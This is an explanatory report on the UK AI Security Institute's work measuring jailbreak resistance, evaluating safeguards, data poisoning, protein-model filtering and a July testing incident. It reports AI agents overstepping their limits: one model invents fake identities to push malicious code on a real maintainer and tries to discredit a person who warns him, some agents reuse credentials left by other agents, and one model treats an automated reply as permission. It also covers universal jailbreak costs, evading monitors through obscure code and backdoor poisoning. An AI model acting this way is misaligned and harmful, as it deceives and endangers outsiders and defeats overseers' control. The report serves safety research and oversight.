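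The UK government announced this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but AISI did not name the systems or say that they came from the same company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, put the time needed to break one provider's latest model at about 30 minutes and another's at five hours. That is a tenfold gap between companies' models of about the same age, so six months of progress may account for much less than the factor of 42.

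The comparison covers only biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The times are also for expert attackers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but a novice could probably copy the public attack on the earlier system almost as fast as an expert. For novices, the gap between the two systems may therefore be larger than a factor of 42.

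The time also depends on what attackers already know. If someone had posted the seven-hour attack online, the next person would have needed only minutes to break the same safeguard. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

AISI also measured whether the system complied, which is different from whether its answer was correct or a novice could use it. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but this effect is smaller in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and compared their scores on science tests with and without the jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The losses were greater on tasks that needed more reasoning,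 and averaged 40% in a preliminary trial of an agent task. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Compliance is becoming a better indicator of useful help as models improve, although someone with a correct answer would still have much more to do to build a weapon.

### Measurements from 2026

AISI still reported its safeguard results in hours in 2026. It took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5, and it often found one within hours in each round of attacks on GPT-5.6. In a December 2025 talk, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biology but only 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The six-hour result suggests that strong protection had been extended to hacking, though these were different models and the testers may have known more about one than another.

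The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard are a weaker measure of its strength when attackers automate their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. An expert could start such a program in an hour and leave it running for a week, so the number of attempts and the price of the computing would measure the safeguard's strength better than the expert's hour.

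FAR.AI's security leaderboard measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how much money it takes to find a jailbreak that defeats them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques against each of four flagship models in July. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

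Working combinations may exist for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even though none were found. If one combination in 330 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all the working ones about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues therefore give only a minimum cost for those two models.

The price also depends on who is attacking. When an experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand, the success rate rose from about 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. This helps to explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand every combination on the leaderboard when AISI still broke its safeguards within hours.

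Developers often publish a refusal rate instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Engineers can easily repeat a refusal test on every version, so it is useful for catching a safeguard that has weakened. The test does not estimate how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak that it doesn't include.

### Uneven protection

Safeguards also vary within a single subject. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, while refusing others in the same category. One reason is that a developer may add a monitor for one kind of misuse and rely on refusal training for the rest. Some subjects are also easier to safeguard because few people have legitimate reasons to ask about them. A company can block most questions about weaponising a virus without annoying many customers, but it can't do the same with questions about software flaws.

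A new version of a model may have stronger safeguards in one area but not in others. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the 10 biological jailbreaks that the expert had found on the older model no longer worked, but the newer model had as many jailbreaks or more in each of the other four areas. Robustness can also fall from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a marked improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of it was gone in Fable 5.1.

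Open-weight models are the easiest to attack, about 15 times easier than closed models according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*. The comparison is slightly artificial, because anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals instead of jailbreaking it.

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and got an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. There was a slight upward trend, but AISI attributes most of the strength of safeguards to the effort that companies put into them.

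GPQA is a crude measure of capability, and the competition predates the models of 2026. But the leaderboard is evidence for the same conclusion, since four companies' flagship models fell into two very different groups. Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or code that the weaker monitor watching it does not, the attacker can use that language or code to communicate with the model undetected.

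AISI doesn't expect every capable model to have good safeguards. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, and in late 2025 open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A strong safeguard on a leading model can still give hospitals time to repair their software or governments time to prepare for a new threat. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It would last a few months if open models caught up at that pace.

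### Five steps for a developer

Measurements that differ in attacker, subject and unit are hard to compare, and a company can choose the most flattering. In February 2025 AISI tried to bring some order to this with the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It consulted developers on the principles and added a template of questions for them to answer. The process has five steps:

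1. The developer states what its safeguards must do. Its usage policy may forbid customers to use the model for malicious cyberattacks. It turns this into a requirement on itself, that the safeguards must prevent such use, and names the attackers it has in mind. An amateur and an intelligence service call for very different protection.
2. It lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards it plans to use.
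3. It gathers evidence that they work, from red teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or check what the developer has collected.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because a safeguard that was strong at launch may fail against a jailbreak that someone invents a month later.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and writes down why. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and suggests publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

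The third step should also include evidence about harmless requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that counts both the dangerous questions a model answers and the legitimate ones it blocks.

The fifth step is the weakest because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets no standard for what counts as enough. A company could complete the process honestly, find that its safeguard lasts six hours and conclude that this is enough. Three months later, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asked which measurements and thresholds would let a developer base a release decision on such a result.

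### From red-team time to a risk estimate

AISI proposes judging safeguards with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its researchers and colleagues at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. Expected harm is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the expected number of successful attacks.

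The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represent every stage of causing a harm, such as making a weapon. Red teamers try to get useful answers to as many as possible. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. It then draws a curve for each red teamer, showing the total number of requests fulfilled over time.

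Account bans make it harder to measure how long a red teamer takes. Clymer and colleagues would leave red teamers' accounts open during testing, as OpenAI did for AISI in 2025, and then add the time that bans would have taken up. A separate team would measure that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The red teamers should be better at evading safeguards than the novices they represent, and they should earn more when they succeed. They should not own shares in the company, because they could then profit from a failed attack.

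The next part, called the uplift model, turns the curves into risk. Specialists estimate four things: the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with the time they spend. The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people persist for that long. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R with and without the protected assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

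Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests per day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where "pre" means before the safeguards and "post" means with them. The novice has the same chance of success after r requests as before, but reaches that point later, and many novices will have given up by then.

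### A worked example

This example illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year and each success does £1 billion of damage. Half of them give up after 30 working days, 30% after 90 days and 20% after 180 days, so they persist for 78 days on average. Without an assistant, their chance of success rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. With an unprotected assistant, it rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and they make one useful request each day.

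| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0.78% | £78 million | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 7.8% | £780 million | £702 million |
| Evasion costs 4 days for every request | 1.56% | £156 million | £78 million |
| Evasion costs 20 days once, then nothing | 5.8% | £580 million | £502 million |
| Evasion costs 1 day once, then nothing | 7.7% | £770 million | £692 million |

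If each request takes four extra days, the novice needs five days to make one day's progress, so his chance of success rises only a fifth as fast. If he instead spends 20 days finding a universal jailbreak, he makes no progress during that time and then works at full speed. In both cases, he has spent 20 days on evasion by the time he has fulfilled five requests. A red-team exercise that stopped there and recorded only the total time spent on evasion would give the two safeguards the same score, although one leaves more than six times as much added damage as the other. If the developer's limit were £100 million, one assistant would pass and the other would fail badly.

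The result in this example depends more on whether the attacker has to repeat the work of evasion for each request than on any other input. If every request takes four days, doubling any one of the number of attempts, the damage or the novices' persistence raises the added damage from £78 million to £156 million, and halving the time per request raises it to £182 million. However, the specialists could be wrong about the number of attempts by far more than a factor of two, and a tenfold error would make the final estimate wrong by the same factor.

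AISI's seven hours amount to one working day, spent once, as in the last row of the table. If novices were as fast as AISI's experts, the improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours would remove less than 2% of the damage that the assistant adds. If novices needed 20 times as long, the row above would apply, and the safeguard would remove more than a quarter of that damage.

For an attack that takes months, how quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks after release can matter more than how long the first expert took to find one. The hypothetical company in the safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and it bans suspicious accounts. If this works, a jailbreak that took 20 days to find may be useless the next day, and the attacker would have to start again.

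### When the estimate fails

A developer still has to notice a new jailbreak and act on it. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need time to turn the model's help into harm. A developer that keeps a promise to respond within one month would therefore be in time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try to cause harm, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

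The one-month grace period makes sense for slow threats such as building a biological weapon, but it is much too long for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a simulated company network in less than a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

The choice of baseline causes another difficulty, because the model estimates how much harm one assistant adds to the harm that would happen without it. If a rival already offers an equally capable assistant that anyone can jailbreak for $58, novices can do nearly as well without the developer's product, and even an unprotected assistant would seem to add little harm. Each company could then make a sound case for weak safeguards by citing the weak safeguards of the others.

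Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends setting misuse limits by expected harm, but it found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical limit. Companies have built some of their strongest safeguards for biology, so the method is least certain in a field where developers might most want to use it.

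### Have developers used these methods?

Developers use parts of both methods, but none appears to have published a completed copy of AISI's template or a full misuse safety case with a risk estimate. AISI presents its example as the work of "a hypothetical AI developer". Some companies may have used the template privately, since AISI consulted them when it wrote the principles.

Google DeepMind came close to endorsing the idea in April 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* said that the company aimed to build safety cases showing that the risk of misuse was "tolerably low". AISI published its example a month later, so the example can't have been the reason.

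Anthropic's testing resembles the first half of the safety case. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight harmful requests and reported how long their attacks had taken to develop. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. But Anthropic took this procedure largely from its own earlier work, which Clymer and colleagues cite for their grading scale, so in this case the institute's researchers borrowed from the company. Anthropic's procedure also measures the strength of the safeguard without going on to estimate harm.

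OpenAI based its claim of greater robustness for GPT-6 Astra on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. AISI asks for this kind of evidence in its third step, but OpenAI was already collecting it for its own releases and doesn't credit AISI's principles.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that companies report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards separately for each way they offer a model, because vetted customers may get a version with weaker safeguards.

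A company could commit to either method in its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that emerging laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. This may also make companies hesitate to commit. To publish a complete safety case, a developer would have to state how much expected harm it considers acceptable, perhaps in deaths per year, and explain that number to the public after an attack.

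## What institutes do when the danger is the model's own conduct

AISI's safety case estimates the harm that people could do with a model's help. A model can also cause harm that nobody wanted. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to get a failed software update working by morning, and the agent breaks into another company's server to get a password it needs. Refusal training doesn't help, because the engineer's request was harmless. An identity check would only confirm that she is an honest customer, and closing her account would punish her for something she didn't ask the agent to do.

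Classifiers can catch some of the model's own misconduct, since attack code looks the same whether a criminal requested it or the model wrote it unprompted. But vetted customers may get a version with weaker classifiers, and a misleading message to a stranger contains no attack code to detect. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI distinguished malicious use of the model from unauthorised action by the model and concluded that its safeguards had to cover both.

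The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as a model reliably acting as intended and respecting the limits it has been given. AISI was already testing alignment in 2025, when it examined a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In one set of tests, AISI has a model do AI safety research inside a simulated company and looks for sabotage.

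Accidents during hacking tests made models' own conduct an urgent subject in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Late that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had accessed three organisations' live systems without permission, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. AISI discovered an accident of its own on 28 July.

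### Four days in July

The AI Security Institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

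In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The model invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Sinan Can Demir, who had no part in the test, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media reported that the model then tried to discredit Demir from another fake account. The maintainer rejected the code.

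One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to CyberScoop, the single GPT-5.6 Sol run that went wrong involved login credentials left by another agent. AISI found that no harm resulted, but judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

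AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had accepted the risk of doing so with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

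These mistakes don't fully explain what happened. Some agents acted this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. A human security tester with the same incomplete instructions would know not to invent people to deceive a stranger.

### Repairs at the institute

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It made three changes with support from the NCSC and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and they get only as much as the test needs. A monitor watches each run and can block an action before it does damage. AISI also designs tests assuming that a capable agent may exceed its task, and checks that the intended solution works.

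*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August against relying on detection after an incident. AISI was essentially doing this in July, when its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after three days. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other tests, but had exempted hacking tests, where agents could do the most damage with an open connection.

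### Astra in a simulated world

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra, AISI built a test to find out whether it would behave like Mythos 5. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which no action could reach a real computer. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, generated the response to every command. When Astra opened a web page, for example, that model generated the page's text.

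The team prepared 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In each one, Astra had a hacking challenge and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In most scenarios, Astra started from a summary of earlier failed attempts. The summary didn't suggest attacking anyone outside the challenge. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they wanted to measure.

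Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios. The rates might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a fake account.

The team looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to exceed its limits in early testing. In 82% of these runs Astra asked the operator for permission to take a particular action, which the two older models never did. No operator was there, and an automatic reply, a default in AISI's Inspect software, told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Its requests would have been useful in a supervised job, because an attentive operator could have refused them.

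When the testers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about 8%. At that rate, a company that ran ten such tasks would have a better than even chance of at least one attempted attack, although these were the scenarios most likely to provoke one.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its system card for Astra described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in the software around the test, where they had no permission to look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and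 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as seriously misaligned.

Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may have learned to leave the test's own software alone without learning to leave strangers alone. OpenAI had warned that a rate of zero in its test did not show that Astra would respect every limit. AISI tested a situation that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the newer model did worse in it.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

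AISI published its investigation of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", so the paper begins with the possibility that it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps in a simulation. They also gave it the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

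With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, while the sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

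Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the harm when asked about it, but often didn't act accordingly during the task. A developer that only asks a model what it would do may get an acceptable answer and still release a model that behaves differently.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was simulated. In one argument, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so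 a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured finishing the task. They can't confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained the model, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the edited summaries contained contradictions, which Mythos 5 noticed, and because an order not to attack would normally come from the user or the developer rather than the agent's own notes. Even so, an agent that finds contradictory evidence about whether its target is a real person should stop and check.

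Järviniemi and colleagues then ran the simulated test from the Astra study on eight models.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
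| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 refrained from the attack mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out.

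### What simulations can show

A simulation lets testers repeat a dangerous situation hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But the results are hard to interpret if the model notices that it is in a simulation. It may attack more than it would in real life because it thinks its targets are imaginary, or behave better than usual because it suspects a test of its alignment.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says its data cannot separate the two explanations.

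Astra's 32% result, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs in the eight-model test, its output correctly described the responses to its commands as fabricated.

The July incident is a good reason not to dismiss that figure, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Astra makes similar mistakes. It once labeled a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. If a model attacks whenever it classifies its surroundings as fake, people's safety depends on that classification never being wrong.

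AISI's tests of Astra are also weak evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it recognized the simulation as fake. In an early version of the test, which OpenAI included in its system card, Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate rose to 29%. Greater realism should have lowered the rate if that were the only cause, but other changes to the test may explain the rise.

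The July runs provide a rough check on the simulations. In July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). In the simulations the rates were 60% and 7%, even though these count only attempts to deliver malicious code. The higher rates are not surprising, because the simulated scenarios were designed to provoke attacks, and they aren't estimates of how often a model would attack in ordinary work. Mythos 5 had the higher rate in both the simulations and the real incident, though the July comparison relies on a single GPT-5.6 Sol run with unauthorised actions.

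Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that the scenario isn't real. Good behaviour deserves less weight. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, rarely saw Astra misbehave in its tests, but at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being tested in about half of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

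### What the developers changed

OpenAI made its largest changes after its own accident. It paused research-cluster work that let models run code or reach the internet, then resumed it step by step with stronger isolation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and its internal monitoring alerts people who can stop a task. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers.

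OpenAI says it introduced the stricter internal controls because of the Hugging Face accident and Astra's hacking ability, and that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for customers. The system card reports AISI's conduct test and its unflattering results in a separate section, but that section doesn't mention any change OpenAI made in response. OpenAI may have thought that the new monitoring and the classifiers, which AISI had switched off for the test, were enough.

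OpenAI responded directly to the July incident by promising to review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, CyberScoop reported. AISI was not the only reason for the review. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private testing company, had a similar incident with an OpenAI model on 29 July, and that both testers disclosed their incidents on 4 August. AISI's most traceable effect on OpenAI in this affair was thus closer supervision of evaluators, including AISI.

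Anthropic also paused testing after its own accidents. Before resuming external cybersecurity tests, it changed the infrastructure and added a classifier that looks for agents trying to break out of a test. The system can block such an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. These measures address the kind of failure Anthropic had found in its own tests, where Claude got out of the sandbox.

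Anthropic worked closely with AISI on the October investigation, with a few researchers on each side studying the full records of the July runs and sharing their findings. Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), the company described the model's behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked less, but the published investigation can't be the reason, because both models had already come out in September. Anthropic could have learned something useful from the July records before then, but there is no public evidence that it did.

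### The evaluator's credibility

As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI relies on the developers' goodwill, and an accident with unprotected models gives a reluctant company a good reason to refuse it access. But it counts in AISI's favour that it published the incident within a week of discovering it, admitted its mistakes and notified the people it could identify. The developers had also just had similar accidents, so they could hardly treat this one as proof of unusual carelessness. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI still got an OpenAI model without cyber safeguards for the tests it published in December. The White House gave a different reason for its September request that companies withhold new models from AISI, so it is unclear whether the accident reduced AISI's access.

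An institute that investigates its own accident has a reason to blame the model, and the developer has a reason to blame the test. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, which is significant given these opposing incentives. AISI has also given METR the records for an independent review. This matters more because AISI began setting out best practice for developers in October, and they may ask whether it follows its own advice.

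The maintainer and Demir had not agreed to take part in any test, and they had no say in whether AISI gave its agents an open internet connection. AISI's agreements with the developers can settle who may use a model and who may see the results, but they do nothing to protect outsiders unless the institute limits what its agents can reach.

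## How published research and guidance change what developers do

AISI's agreements also leave out most of the people who build AI models. A university group that trains a model on proteins, or a start-up that adapts an open-weight chatbot, has no contract with an institute and may never speak to its staff. These developers can still read an institute's papers or download its testing tools, and their customers may expect them to follow practices that larger companies have already adopted.

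The British government intended the *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly as a "shared evidence base" for officials, companies and researchers, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The trade association techUK then gave companies the main results, including those on hacking and safeguards, with page numbers, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

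This kind of influence is hard to trace. A company that changes how it collects training data after reading a paper has no reason to say so, and may have been planning the change anyway.

### A few bad documents in a very large pile

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from websites that strangers can edit. An attacker could add documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

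Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models from scratch on data that included malicious documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

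Souly and colleagues found that poisoning the largest dataset took nearly the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, the largest would have taken about 43 times as many. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute poisoned documents. Spot checks also become less useful, because if the dataset grows 43-fold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, a random sample of a given size is up to 43 times less likely to contain one. The developer needs a way to search for poisoned documents, or to test the finished model for backdoors, that works even when those documents are extremely rare.

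The largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the pattern might not hold at greater sizes. Souly and colleagues called for more research on defences. Anthropic's researchers knew the result before publication, but its rivals and anyone who wanted to poison a model had to learn of it from the paper. Publishing made sense despite that risk, because developers who trusted large training sets to dilute poisoned data would have had little reason to look for a defence.

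### Filtering what a protein model learns

Most developers of biological models have no safeguards to improve. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95% of frontier language models, but on only 1.4% of the other notable biological models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers usually release these specialised models with open weights, and some have cited training data filtering as a reason open release is acceptable.

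The institute wanted to know how well filtering training data works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of these chains, much as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full set of proteins and others on sets without viral proteins, varying how widely they filtered.

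They then tested whether each model could predict hidden parts of a protein, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left them about as good at everything else. In the mutation test, predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. Filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins the two groups improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

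Broad filters worked better than narrow ones. In models with 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives worsened viral predictions about 1.6 times as much as removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries, but still less than 5% of the data, and the models' other predictions barely worsened. Developers who filter their data therefore have little reason to choose a narrow filter.

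Further training on the kind of data that the filter had removed undid the protection. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a serious obstacle for much larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues did not test any.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study whose co-authors include AISI's Geoffrey Irving and Xander Davies, sounds more encouraging. It found that filtering in language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens. Developers can fairly call that durable compared with refusal training, which a few hundred steps can undo. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even this much training would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because one measures the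 safeguard's strength in training steps and the other in dollars.

The price does not account for the knowledge needed to train a model or the work of finding and preparing the data, although most protein data is public. The tests also measured skill with viral proteins in general, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to the danger of a biological weapon. On the other hand, Maiwald and colleagues tried only one way of undoing the filter, and cheaper ones may exist.

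Filtering is still worth doing because it removes an ability from the model, and most people who download the model will use it unchanged. But it is a poor reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the model or to the data needed to retrain it.

### Rebuilding a tool from its description

Restricting access to a model helps only if outsiders can't easily build their own. Some developers of biological tools keep the code and weights private but publish a scientific paper describing the method. On the same day as the filtering study, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced an experiment to test whether an AI agent could rebuild such a tool from its paper.

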